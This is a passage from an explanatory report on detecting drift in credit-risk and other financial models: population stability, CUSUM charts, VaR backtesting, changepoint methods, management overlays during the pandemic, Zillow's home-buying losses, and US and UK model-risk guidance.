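No band can lower the total, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Lenders commonly treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.2 or 0.25 as a significant shift. The calculation below uses the earlier example of the phone app, which attracted younger people with thin credit records.

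| Band | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| B | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| C | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| D | 25% | 60% | 0.306 |

The total is 0.59, more than twice the higher threshold, although every band in that example defaulted exactly as often as the model predicted.

The thresholds also ignore sample size. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (number of bands − 1) × (1 / old cases + 1 / new cases). With ten bands and 100 applicants in each sample, that is 0.18, which looks like a moderate shift. With large samples it is almost zero. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports a PSI of 0.0017 or less on every variable in a simulated population that had not changed. A PSI of 0.05 at a large bank may therefore reflect a real change, even though it counts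 as stable under the rule of thumb.

Over a long period, real borrowers change so much that the alarm may never stop. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) fitted a logistic model to LendingClub loans from 2008 and compared the next ten years of loans with them. The PSI of the features was 0.51 in 2009 and reached 1.96 in 2018. An alert that combined four input checks rose to "critical" in 2011 and stayed there until the data ended. Although Solozobov describes this as a stress test, since lenders rarely leave a model unchanged for a decade, staff learn little from an alert that stays at "critical" for eight years.

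### Why input checks miss concept drift

Staff can monitor the PSI, the model's scores or its confidence, but all three depend only on the applicants' features. If the mix of applicants stays the same, these measures stay the same too, whatever the borrowers do later. In the earlier example, in which rents jumped and defaults quadrupled, the PSI would have stayed at zero, apart from random variation.

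Solozobov confirmed this by changing the recorded outcomes of up to a quarter of the loans in a year and leaving the features alone. If the changed loans were a random sample, the default rate for 2013 would have risen from 16% to 33%, but all the input checks gave exactly the same readings as before. This was guaranteed because the features had not changed, so it shows only that the software worked as intended, but it does illustrate how large a change these checks can miss.

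In practice the features often move a little when the outcomes do, and an input check may or may not detect this. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a gradual change in a non-financial dataset with 22 features. The share of the model's positive predictions that were right fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Tests on the three most important features found nothing unusual, while tests on other features produced occasional alerts even before the change began.

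Some people also have a reason to keep the features looking normal. Whitmore's *Anticipating market model failure* reports that during the American mortgage boom, firms that packaged loans into bonds raised the average credit score of a pool by including recent immigrants. These borrowers had high scores because they had never borrowed before and so had never missed a payment. A rating agency that monitored average scores would have seen nothing wrong.

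### Checking predictions against outcomes

Once outcomes are known, a lender can check calibration by cohort. It groups loans by the month it made them and compares the number of defaults the model predicted with the number that occurred. It should do this within risk groups as well as overall. It should also compare defaults with the model's prediction, not with last year's default rate, because raw rates can be misleading, as a comparison of mortgages from 2006 and 2010 shows.

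*Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) uses data from Fannie Mae, the government-backed American mortgage company. The default rate was 2.88% for loans from the second quarter of 2006 and 0.58% for those from the same quarter of 2010. Lenders had tightened their standards after the crisis and turned away many risky applicants. Among borrowers with credit scores below 706, the rate fell from 6.36% to 2.77%, so they too seemed to have become safer.

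But tighter lending had made the low-score borrowers of 2010 a more select group in other respects. A gradient-boosted model fitted to the 2006 loans predicted that 2.4% of them would default. The actual rate was 2.77%, so borrowers who looked the same on paper defaulted about 15% more often than the model implied. Population drift had lowered the default rate while concept drift raised it, and a lender that looked only at the falling rate would have missed the concept drift.

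To find where the two periods differed, Lesnik and Schäfer fitted a second boosted model to the 2010 loans, then fitted 15 simple rules and a constant to the difference between the two models' scores. One rule subtracts 1.98 points for borrowers with a credit score below 706, which they read as evidence that such borrowers had become less creditworthy.

Part of the gap could instead come from falling mortgage rates. Rates fell between 2006 and 2010, so an interest rate that only the safest borrowers could get in 2006 was ordinary by 2010. If the 2006 model used the interest rate, as the rules do, it would have rated many ordinary borrowers as very safe. In fact, the largest penalty among the rules, 2.92 points, is for loans at rates between 5.25% and 6%. The gap of 0.37 percentage points is small, and the paper does not give the number of low-score loans behind it. Both researchers work for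 Stratyfy, a company that sells credit-risk software.

### Adding up small excesses

A bank that waits for one shocking month may overlook a small rise that persists. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the excess:

Uₜ = max(0, Uₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − μ₀ − K)

Here Xₜ is the number of defaults in month t's cohort, μ₀ is the number expected, and K is half the smallest rise the bank wants to detect quickly. The bank raises an alarm when U passes a limit, H. Suppose it makes 1,000 loans a month with a predicted default rate of 2%, so μ₀ is 20. It wants to detect a rise to 26, so K is 3, and it sets H at 15.

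| Cohort | Defaults | Defaults − 23 | Running total U |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| February | 27 | 4 | 5 |
| March | 26 | 3 | 8 |
| April | 28 | 5 | 13 |
| May | 27 | 4 | 17 |

The alarm comes with the May cohort, though none of the five months was remarkable on its own. Defaults tend to cluster, so a real bank would need a higher limit to avoid more frequent false alarms.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to individual predictions. Each case adds to or subtracts from the total, depending on how much better or worse a miscalibrated version of the forecast would have predicted the outcome. If the bank is watching for a doubling of the odds of default, a default on a loan with a PD of 2% adds 0.67, and a repayment subtracts 0.02. The bank needs only the predictions and the outcomes, so it can use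 the chart on a model it bought and can't inspect. The researchers tried it on a neural network that sorts pictures of vehicles from pictures of animals, where outcomes are available much sooner than in lending.

### Counting value at risk exceptions

Trading firms use a simpler method and count exceptions, which are days when the loss exceeds the value at risk (VaR) figure. Under the Basel Committee's traffic-light rule, a bank counts its exceptions over 250 trading days at the 1% level, where a correct model should produce 2.5 on average. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. Capital requirements rise through the yellow zone and are highest in the red.

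One year of data does not reliably separate good models from bad ones. A correct model has an 11% chance of producing five or more exceptions. A model whose losses exceed VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. The count also doesn't reflect how far a loss exceeds VaR. In the earlier share-desk example, a loss of £2.5 million and a loss of £60 million would each have counted as one exception.

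*Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (Moldenhauer and Pitera, 2017) adapted the count so that the size of losses matters. The bank adds the capital it held each day to that day's profit or loss, then sorts the results from worst to best. Starting with the worst, it counts how many results it can add together while the sum stays negative. If the results are −4, −1, 1, 2 and 3, the running sums are −4, −5, −4, −2 and 1, so the count is four. One enormous loss raises the count a lot because it takes many good days to offset.

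Even good tests of extreme losses need long records. In simulations for *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026), the tests were more likely to detect that a bank had understated its expected shortfall over 500 days than over 250, and more likely still over 1,000, about four years of trading. Evidence built up more slowly when extreme losses were more common, which is when an understatement matters most.

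### Modelling the shift itself

A Markov-switching model, which the economist James Hamilton popularised in 1989, assumes that the economy moves between a few regimes that can't be observed directly, and estimates the probability of each from the data. Suppose a small lender's loans default at 2% in the calm regime and 8% in the bad one. Each month there is a 1% chance of moving from calm to bad and a 5% chance of moving back. The lender initially puts the probability of the bad regime at 5%, and the chance of switching raises this to 5.7% for the coming month.

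The next cohort of 100 loans has five defaults. Five defaults are about 2.5 times as likely under the bad regime as under the calm one, so the probability of the bad regime rises to 13%. The following cohort has six defaults, which are about 11 times as likely under the bad regime, and the probability rises to 63%. The lender can then forecast a default rate between the two regimes' rates, about 5.6% for the month after, without having to either trust the old model or discard it.

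To use this method, the lender has to know roughly what the bad regime looks like. If its records contain no bad years, it has no data for estimating the 8%. The model also has to assign every event to one of its regimes, and the pandemic, with very high unemployment and few missed payments, resembled neither a normal boom nor a normal recession.

Bayesian changepoint detection does not assume that old regimes return. In the version that Ryan Adams and David MacKay published in 2007, the model tracks the probability of each possible date for the latest break. Suppose the larger bank, with 1,000 loans a month and a long record of 2% defaults, assumes a 1% chance of a break each month, after which the default rate could be anything between 0% and 10%. A cohort with 35 defaults raises the probability of a break to only about 14%, because the range of possible new default rates is so wide that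 no particular number of defaults is very likely. A second cohort with 35 defaults raises it to 93%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed frequency of breaks. If the bank thinks the chance of a break is one in a thousand each month, the same two cohorts raise the probability that one has occurred to only 55%. Nobody can estimate that frequency well from a few decades of records, so the bank has to choose it, and that choice affects how much evidence the bank will need before it concludes that a break has occurred.

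### What the bank loses while it waits

All the outcome checks are subject to label delay. A lender that makes 1,000 loans a month and waits twelve months for each outcome will have made about 12,000 loans before it has the first full monthly result. Suppose the default rate on its £10,000 loans rises from 2% to 8% in January. As in the earlier example, the lender then loses an average of £360 more per loan than it allowed for, or about £4.3 million across the 12,000 loans.

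A small rise may cost less but takes longer to find. If the rate goes from 2% to 2.6%, the lender loses an extra £36 per loan. The CUSUM chart above takes about six cohorts on average to detect this rise, so the lender makes some 18,000 loans first and loses about £650,000. If it then needs six months to validate and approve a new scorecard, it makes another 6,000 loans.

Fraud teams face shorter delays of about 30 to 180 days, but criminals change their methods faster than borrowers do. Solozobov (2026) calls this delay the blind period in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, which reviews ways to estimate a model's performance during it. One popular method estimates the model's accuracy from its predicted probabilities, assuming they are still right. For a thousand borrowers with PDs of 2%, it assumes 20 defaults even if 80 will occur. The estimate is therefore least reliable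 after concept drift, when the lender most needs it.

### What false alarms cost

A bank could shorten the delay by acting on weaker evidence, but it would get more false alarms. If it tests 100 sound models every month at a 1% error rate, it should expect 100 × 12 × 0.01 = 12 false alarms a year. Suppose two other models fail each year and the tests detect both. Only one alarm in seven is then genuine, and staff who have investigated a dozen sound models may be slow to take the next alarm seriously.

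The bank can raise the limit, but only by waiting longer. The table compares rules for cohorts of 1,000 loans when the predicted default rate is 2% and the true rate rises to 2.6%. The figures are approximate and leave out label delay.

| Rule | False alarms a year, 100 models | Average wait to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 28 or more defaults in a month | 60 | 3 months |
| 32 or more defaults in a month | 9 | 7 months |
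| 36 or more defaults in a month | 1 | over 2 years |
| CUSUM with a limit of 15 | 3 | 6 months |

The CUSUM rule does better than the middle rule on both counts because it keeps the evidence from earlier months. All four rules would detect a sudden jump to 8% in the first cohort, so the choice hardly matters in that case.

Repeated testing causes the same problem in markets. Dimitriadis and Hoga (2026), in *Systemic Risk Surveillance*, point out that a bank that repeats a one-off test every day will eventually reject even a perfect model. They set their limits so that the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period stays below a chosen level. They monitored forecasts of how far US banks' shares would fall when the wider market was in distress. In turbulent periods, including the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, their tests rejected a model that assumed constant correlations between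 shares, but not one that let the correlations change.

Another approach works like a bet against the model at the odds the model implies. Suppose a tester starts with £1 and bets that loans to which the model assigns a PD of 2% default 3.9% of the time. Each default multiplies the stake by 1.96 and each repayment multiplies it by 0.98. If 2% is right, the tester gains nothing on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches £20 is at most one in twenty, however long the betting lasts. If 3.9% is right, the stake usually reaches £20 within a few hundred loans. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a calibration monitor of this type. The monitor is insensitive just after launch, and it can also raise an alarm when calibration improves, so staff have to check the direction of the change.

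Statisticians can also use conformal test martingales, which score how unusual each new case looks, to test whether new cases come from the same source as the old ones. These tests have blind spots. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, constructed very large shifts that leave the scores unchanged. Suppose an outcome equals half of some feature plus random noise, and the test scores each case by the distance between the outcome and half the feature. If the feature rises by 10 on average and the outcome by 5, the scores still look normal. The forecasts also remain accurate, so a lender that cares only about pricing each loan would lose nothing by missing this shift. Other blind spots may do more harm. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) proves that any new source of data has a closest undetectable version, and demonstrates this with altered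 images of letters that a monitor set up on handwritten digits did not detect.

### Finding out what changed

After an alarm, whether a bank should repair the model depends on the cause. In credit, a common trigger for alarms is a fall in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which measures how well scores separate people who default from people who repay. KS is the largest gap, at any score, between the percentage of defaulters and the percentage of repayers who fall below that score. If the gap is widest at a score that 60% of defaulters and 20% of repayers fall below, KS is 40 percentage points.

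*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) sets out an order for ruling out causes of a fall in KS other than a worsening model. The bank first resamples its data to see whether the fall is larger than chance would produce. It then reweights the old loans to match the new mix of products, then the new mix of features, and recalculates the old KS each time. If the reweighted KS is close to the new one, the change in mix explains the fall. Any fall left unexplained counts as evidence against the model.

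Wang, who validates models at Citigroup, tested the procedure on simulated loans. In one case, the mix of two products changed from 70:30 to 30:70, and KS fell from 59.8% to 45.8%. After reweighting, only a 1.5% fall remained. In another case, the model itself had decayed and KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, while the reweighted figure stayed at 75.4%. The reweighting relies on a classifier meant to distinguish old applicants from new ones. When the two groups were identical by design, its AUC was 0.644 instead of about 0.5, which a validator could easily mistake for a real difference between applicants.

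*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* found a change that a lender could mostly fix by recalibration. It applied models fitted to LendingClub loans from 2013 to loans from 2016, whose recorded default rate was 23.3%, up from 15.6%. The models ranked borrowers as well as before, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.66, but their calibration error was 7 to 8 percentage points. Raising every PD by the same amount on the log-odds scale cut that error to between 0.5 and 3 points. Models trained on the 2016 loans had an AUC only 0.013 higher on average. These results suggest that overall risk rose while the features kept roughly the same relationship to default.

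The researchers also tested whether their checks could detect subtler changes by altering some of the 2016 outcomes to create a false new relation between features and default. The checks did not respond clearly when 1.5% or 4.6% of the outcomes were changed. At 9.2%, only the random forests detected the change by the researchers' standard. The lack of evidence for concept drift therefore rules out only large drift.

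The rise in defaults may be partly an artifact of the dataset, which leaves out loans still in progress. A three-year loan that ended early had either defaulted or been paid off ahead of time, so if the 2016 loans were still young when LendingClub's records closed, many good borrowers would be missing. The file doesn't record the length of the loans, so the researchers could not check. The same problem may affect other studies of late LendingClub loans, including Solozobov's, in which 27% of the 2017 loans defaulted.

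### Early indicators

Lenders can see signs of trouble before a full year has passed, because some borrowers miss payments almost at once. Suppose a quarter of the people who will default within a year miss a payment by month three. A cohort of 1,000 loans should then have five such borrowers at a 2% default rate and 20 at an 8% rate. The lender would notice the rise to 8% after 3,000 loans instead of 12,000, which saves £3.2 million in the example. A rise to 2.6% would add only one or two early missed payments a month, too few to stand out.

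This shortcut also relies on a status quo assumption, that defaults will follow the usual timetable. A jump in winter energy bills would not affect the early payments on loans made in spring. The payment pauses of 2020 changed the timetable too.

A lender can also watch its market. Whitmore argues that models fail when competition pushes firms into new strategies, and that risk managers can detect this early by watching for rapid growth, sudden changes in market share and higher advertising spending. The subprime lender Ameriquest increased its lending from $4 billion in 2000 to $39 billion in 2003, moving from eleventh place to first. Its advertising budget grew from $65 million in 2002 to $365 million in 2004. Lending standards were also falling. Whitmore cites research on 50 million mortgages, which found that lenders refused fewer subprime applicants in cities where more lenders competed.

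These facts were visible years before most of the losses, but Whitmore selected them in 2014, after the outcome was known. Markets also grow quickly for harmless reasons, and Whitmore doesn't count how often these signals would have given a false alarm. The signals are better suited to deciding where to look than to deciding whether to replace a model. For example, a lender that saw Ameriquest's growth could have checked how many of its own recent borrowers had proved their income.

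Disagreement between models is an easier signal to monitor. *Black-box model risk in finance* suggests running simple hand-built strategies alongside a complex model and investigating where their performance differs sharply. A lender could make a similar comparison before outcomes are known by scoring every new applicant with both its current model and one fitted to a past crisis. A widening gap between the scores would identify the borrowers whose risk depends most on calm conditions continuing.

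### Recalibration and retraining after an alarm

When the January cohort finally shows 80 defaults instead of 20, the lender has enough data to recalibrate its model but not to retrain it. Chance error on a count of 80 is about 11%, so the lender can raise all its PDs roughly fourfold and be close to right on average. If it instead refits the model to the latest three years of loans with known outcomes, 35 of the 36 monthly cohorts have 20 defaults each and only one has 80. The retrained model's average PD is then 780 / 36,000, or 2.2%, when the true rate is 8%. A lender that responds to an alarm with its usual retraining could therefore approve a new model that is nearly as wrong as the old one.

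Retraining helps over longer periods. Rahman and Tabassum compared four policies for updating a gradient-boosted model from 2010 to 2018. The fourth updated the model only when the applicants' features had moved by more than a set amount, and usually only if the model's results had also worsened.

| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 points |
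| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5 points |
| Update when triggered (one retraining, two recalibrations) | 0.641 | 3.2 points |

The triggered policy achieved about 60% of the improvement in ranking with one retraining instead of nine. Its calibration was only slightly better than with no updates. Recalibrating every year reduced the average error but made it vary more from year to year, because each correction fitted the previous year's conditions. Rahman and Tabassum conclude that selective updates can give steadier results than constant retraining, but the evidence is weak because the ranges for all four policies over the nine years overlapped. They also chose the trigger levels using the same nine years on which they tested them, whereas a real lender would have had to choose in advance.

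Frequent retraining has drawbacks beyond the staff time it takes. Insurers retrain often because most of their policies last only a year or so, and *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) warns that an update can change a model's structure and predictions so much that the firm rejects the update. A customer whose premium rises by 20% will want a better explanation than a change in the model's structure.

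While a lender waits for enough data to retrain its model, it could use conformal prediction to identify the applicants for whom the old model is least reliable. This method replaces a single forecast with a set of possible outcomes. A clear case gets the set "repay", while an uncertain one gets "repay or default" and could be sent to an underwriter. The method uses recent cases with known outcomes to make the sets wide enough to include the true outcome 90% of the time.

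That 90% is only an average. If the sets contain the correct outcome for 95% of 900 familiar applicants and 45% of 100 unfamiliar ones, they are right for 900 out of 1,000, and the guarantee holds. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in simulated data and medical images, where standard methods reached 90% overall but fell well below it on cases that were hard for the old model. The paper's method trains a second, smaller model to predict where the old one will be wrong, then widens the sets for those cases. This improved coverage of the hard cases without making the other sets much larger.

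Two of the researchers work at Capital One, a large American card lender, but they did not test the method on loans. The method needs about 200 to several thousand labelled cases from the new conditions, and works better with more. The invented bank makes that many loans in a few weeks or months, but has to wait a year before it can label them.

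## How institutions overrule their models

A lender that has had an alarm about its model but lacks the outcome data to retrain it doesn't have to keep acting on the old estimates. Its staff can override the model in several ways, each of which changes a different decision. A loan officer can approve an applicant despite a low score without changing the bank's loss provisions, and a finance director can raise those provisions without changing who gets a loan.

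### Ways to depart from a model

An override is a human decision that departs from a model's output in a single case. An overlay is a management adjustment to a model's output for a whole portfolio. Institutions also change cut-offs, set fixed floors or margins, and sometimes suspend a model.

| Form | Who usually decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Loan officer or underwriter | Approves an applicant with a PD of 7% after seeing a signed job contract |
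| Changed cut-off | Credit committee | Refuses anyone with a PD above 1.5% instead of 6% |
| Overlay | Committee of finance and risk managers | Adds 30% to the expected losses on all personal loans |
| Floor or margin | Regulator or board | Treats any PD below 0.05% as 0.05% |
| Suspension | Senior manager responsible for the model | Sends every application to underwriters |

If defaults quadruple, as in the earlier example of four risk bands, but the model still ranks borrowers correctly, overrides make little difference. Suppose the model approves 1,000 loans a month, 80 of which would default, and underwriters refuse 50 of the 1,000. Even if the refused borrowers are twice as likely to default as the average, the refusals prevent only eight of the 80 defaults.

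A new cut-off works better. Borrowers with a modelled probability of default of 1.5% now have a true probability of 6%, so the credit committee can restore its old standard by refusing bands C and D. The bank would lose about £200 a loan after its other costs if it lent to all four bands, but it makes about £45 a loan if it lends only to A and B. That is still far below the planned £180 because the interest rates for A and B are also too low.

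The new cut-off does not affect loans the bank has already made. On the 4,000 loans in that example, the model predicted 85 defaults and a loss of £510,000, but the true figures were 340 defaults and £2.04 million. The bank needs an overlay of £1.53 million to cover the difference.

Regulators set floors in advance, so the floors apply even if nobody notices a shift. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank can't use a probability of default below 0.05% for most loans when it calculates capital. Once the rules are fully in force, a bank also can't use its own models to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, below 72.5% of the figure from the regulators' standard formula. If the formula gives £100 million and the model £50 million, the bank has to use £72.5 million. The drawback is that once a bank has reached the floor, making its safest loans safer doesn't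 lower its capital requirement.

An override applies to a single case, but a cut-off or an overlay stays in place until a committee changes it. People also do not always depart from a model in the cautious direction. Some Moody's committees, for example, accepted smaller cushions against losses than their model calculated.

### Loss provisions in the pandemic

The best-documented overlays are the ones banks added to their loan loss provisions from 2020 onwards. Since 2018, banks in most countries outside the United States have followed the accounting standard IFRS 9, which requires them to set money aside for expected losses as well as losses that have already occurred. For an ordinary loan (Stage 1), the bank provides for losses expected over the next twelve months. If the borrower's risk has risen significantly, the loan moves to Stage 2, and the bank provides for losses expected over the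 loan's remaining life.

Banks calculate these losses mostly with regression models that turn economic forecasts into probabilities of default. In the spring of 2020 the forecasts were dire, and the models produced very high loss estimates. In Britain and the United States, government support kept many borrowers paying, so banks reduced the estimates by hand.

A year later the models underestimated losses, because the same government support had kept arrears low and the economic forecasts had improved. No model had a variable for that support, so banks, which had lowered the models' figures the year before, now had to raise them.

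The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, used auditors' reports to measure the adjustments. It shared its findings with banks' finance chiefs in *Thematic feedback from the 2020/2021 round of written auditor reporting* (Saporta, 2021).

| Date | Average effect on modelled losses | Range across firms |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | −9% | More than −30% to +73% |
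| June 2021 | +21% | +7% to +78% |

Suppose a bank's model estimates losses of £100 million in June 2020 and £75 million a year later. With the average adjustments, the bank would hold provisions of about £91 million on both dates. Its staff would in effect have decided that the outlook had barely changed.

The ranges are wide enough that, of two banks with modelled losses of £100 million each in June 2020, one could have set aside less than £70 million and the other £173 million. Some of that difference must reflect different borrowers, since a lender to hotels had more reason to expect losses than a lender to pharmacies, and some must reflect different models. The averages don't show how much comes from these causes and how much from disagreement about the future.

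Saporta accepted that banks needed the adjustments but criticised how they made them. Firms relied on improvised processes and data outside their normal controls. Some postponed independent reviews of their models so that staff could work on the adjustments. Few had investigated why the modelled losses were implausibly low, so they couldn't tell a temporary distortion in the data from a lasting fault in the model. A bank that didn't know the cause might remove an adjustment it still needed.

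Some banks also delayed recalibration to keep distorted pandemic data out of their models. The decision was reasonable, but it left them with a backlog of models built on data several years old. Saporta noted that similar problems had followed earlier crises, when lenders had also let struggling borrowers postpone payments, and that few banks had a clear process for choosing which years of data to use.

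### Why the overlays stayed

The European Central Bank asked 51 banks about their provisions in November 2022 and again a year later. Overlays made up roughly a quarter of the provisions on performing loans (those that borrowers are still repaying), with no visible downward trend by the end of 2023, according to the ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024). Many people had expected overlays to shrink as normal data returned.

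One reason is that new problems kept arising, including the war in Ukraine, energy shortages, inflation and higher interest rates, and banks had little or no data on how such events affect defaults. The ECB thinks an overlay is the best solution when data is lacking, provided the bank bases it on a sound method such as a simulation. It considers it worse to force a new risk into a statistical model without enough data, and worst to ignore the risk. Supervisors therefore wanted some of these overlays. After they used the first review to press banks to provide for climate and environmental risks, the share that did so rose from 16% to 55%.

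Between 12% and 21% of the banks, depending on the risk, relied instead on older models that turn forecasts of the whole economy into probabilities of default (PDs). These models miss risks that affect only a small group of borrowers. Suppose a tenth of a bank's loans are to exporters, and a trade war raises their PD from 2% to 20% while other borrowers stay at 2%. The average PD rises to 3.8%. If national output barely changes, a model based on it will still put the average PD at about 2%.

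Many banks also added overlays to their total provisions without assessing which loans had become riskier. A five-year loan of £10,000 with a 2% annual probability of default, on which the bank would lose 60% after a default, has a twelve-month expected loss of £120. If the probability of default doubles, an overlay that doubles the total gives £240. But if the rise is large enough to move the loan to Stage 2, the bank should provide for expected losses over all five years, about £1,100 before allowing for repayments and interest. The ECB found the most serious faults in this area, including breaches of the accounting standard. Only 49% of the banks linked their adjustments to these stages even in part, and those that didn't had lower provisions.

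The ECB also found that banks with higher profits before provisions had larger overlays but not larger modelled losses. It concluded that some banks were using overlays to manage their reported earnings. A bank that sets aside an extra £10 million in a good year can release the money in a bad one, which makes its profits look steadier.

The link is only a correlation among 51 banks on one date. Banks that lend to riskier customers at higher rates would also have high profits and large overlays, though their modelled losses should then have been high too. A more plausible innocent explanation is that banks earned more from higher interest rates in 2023 and also expected those rates to hurt borrowers in ways their models missed. To test this explanation, a supervisor would need to follow each bank through a bad year and see whether it released its overlay when the risk passed or when its profits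 fell.

At many banks the risk department led the work on overlays, with few checks from anyone else. The ECB found that 44% of the banks didn't describe a clear division of responsibilities and gave finance and business staff little or no part in the process. A third relied too heavily on subjective judgement, and the ECB rated only 30 banks as satisfactory on governance.

### When an overlay becomes the new assumption

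An overlay added because conditions have changed can outlast those conditions. Suppose a bank adds 30% to a probability of default (PD) of 2% when energy bills jump, which gives 2.6%. Two years later it refits the model to loans made while bills were high, and the model itself now gives 2.6%. If nobody removes the overlay, the PD becomes 3.4%, and the bank has counted the same problem twice. If bills instead fall back and the true PD returns to 2%, the unchanged overlay keeps the estimate at 2.6%.

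Nobody has much reason to object to the surplus, because auditors and supervisors worry more about provisions that are too small, and a manager can keep the overlay as a reserve for a difficult year. The bank is also under less pressure to repair the old model, because the total after the overlay looks sensible. The same problem arose in the earlier case of a bank that kept multiplying all its PDs by a new factor.

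The consultancy d-fine (2026), which advises banks on overlays, reports that some euro-area banks still hold broad overlays at 50% to 60% of their pandemic peak. In Britain, by contrast, Bailey (2025) wrote in a PRA letter, *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)*, that adjustments for borrowers who might struggle with payments or refinancing had generally shrunk. This had happened, for example, where many households had already absorbed the shock to their incomes.

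A bank could require a record of each overlay's cause, the evidence that would show the cause had gone, and a date to check for that evidence. This would be better than giving each overlay an automatic expiry date, which would make anyone who wanted to keep it justify doing so, but could also produce the early releases that Saporta warned about.

The PRA also wants banks to test predictions both with and without the adjustment. Suppose the model predicts 200 defaults and the overlay raises this to 260. If 255 occur, the overlay was right and the model needs repair, but if 210 occur, the overlay was the mistake. In the first case, a bank that tested only the adjusted total would find it accurate and might leave the model unrepaired for years.

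Bailey also described a way to deal with the status quo assumption before it fails. Some banks define operating boundaries, the range of economic conditions in which they expect a model to work. If inflation stayed between 0% and 3% in the training data, the bank records those limits and reviews the model when actual or forecast inflation goes above 3%, so it doesn't have to wait a year for defaults to reveal a problem. Better practice was to require boundaries for every new model and test how it responds outside them, but some firms had no such process and no plan for one. Boundaries protect a bank only against changes in the variables they cover, so a bank that set them for inflation and unemployment could still miss a jump in rents.

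### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow's own documents and reporting at the time suggest that its 2021 failure, often blamed on too much trust in an algorithm, also involved managers overruling that algorithm in the more expensive direction.

Zillow Offers bought homes from owners who wanted a quick sale, made light repairs and resold them. It estimated sale prices with machine learning, including a neural network also used for Zillow's public price estimates. In a letter to shareholders on 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the business. It had bought 9,680 homes between July and September, up from 3,805 in the previous quarter, and sold only 3,032. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

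Press reports that month described what managers had done. Early in the year, prices rose so fast that Zillow's offers were too low, and it bought fewer houses than planned. Bloomberg reported that Zillow then adjusted its algorithms to make higher offers, just before price growth slowed. The Wall Street Journal described an internal push, known as Project Ketchup, to catch up with a rival. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that it had added overlays to the algorithm's prices to win more sales.

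This correction is risky. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 today, prices are rising by 1.5% a month, and Zillow expects to resell it after five months for about $431,000. If repairs, interest and selling costs take 6% of the resale price, Zillow can offer $405,000 and break even. But if prices stop rising on the day it buys, it resells for $400,000, keeps $376,000 after costs and loses $29,000. A manager who raised offers because the model was lagging behind a fast market was assuming that prices would keep rising quickly.

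Zillow's loss depended as much on the number of houses it bought as on the price it paid. It held 9,790 homes at the end of September, so the write-down came to about $31,000 each. Whatever the model's errors, managers chose to buy more homes than in the spring. Had they not, Zillow would have held about 3,900, and the same write-down per house would have totaled about $120 million instead of $304 million.

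The accounts of staff decisions came mostly from unnamed employees and plaintiffs, and they don't show how much of the loss came from the higher offers and how much from the forecasts. Zillow also had trouble finding enough workers to repair the houses, which slowed resales. Still, the reports agree that people pushed prices up. Human control that only gave staff more power to depart from the model might have made the loss larger.

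The often-quoted $881 million is the 2021 pre-tax loss of the Zillow business that bought and sold homes. It includes staff, interest and the cost of closing the business as well as write-downs. Zillow's total loss that year was smaller, at $528 million, because its other businesses made money.

### Model-risk guidance in the United States

In April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on models, which had applied since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, jointly with two other agencies. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

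The new guidance still says banks should test a model before using it, compare its predictions with outcomes, and watch for changes in customers, products and markets. If a model no longer performs as expected, the guidance lists overlays among the possible responses, along with adjusting or rebuilding the model. It also retains "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. People at Moody's criticised its models but lacked that standing.

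The guidance isn't binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank only for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Supervisors were slow to press Silicon Valley Bank over its interest-rate risk, and removing one ground for early criticism could make such delays more likely. The agencies justify this flexibility by arguing that a practice suited to one bank may be wasteful at another.

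The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing, although banks should still set their own controls for them. It covers gradient-boosted scorecards and presumably also tabular foundation models that output only PDs, though it doesn't mention the latter. It also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, so a bank that calculates an overlay by multiplying two cells may not have to treat the calculation as a model.

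In a separate bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative models and agents. For now, American banks have general principles for scorecards but no model-risk guidance from these agencies for AI assistants that draft credit reviews.

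### Model-risk rules in Britain

The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, applies to banks that have permission to calculate capital with their own models. These banks must keep a list of their models, rank them by risk, have independent staff validate them, and put a named senior manager in charge of the overall framework for managing model risk. They also need a process for adjusting a model's output, and for restricting or stopping the use of a model that performs badly.

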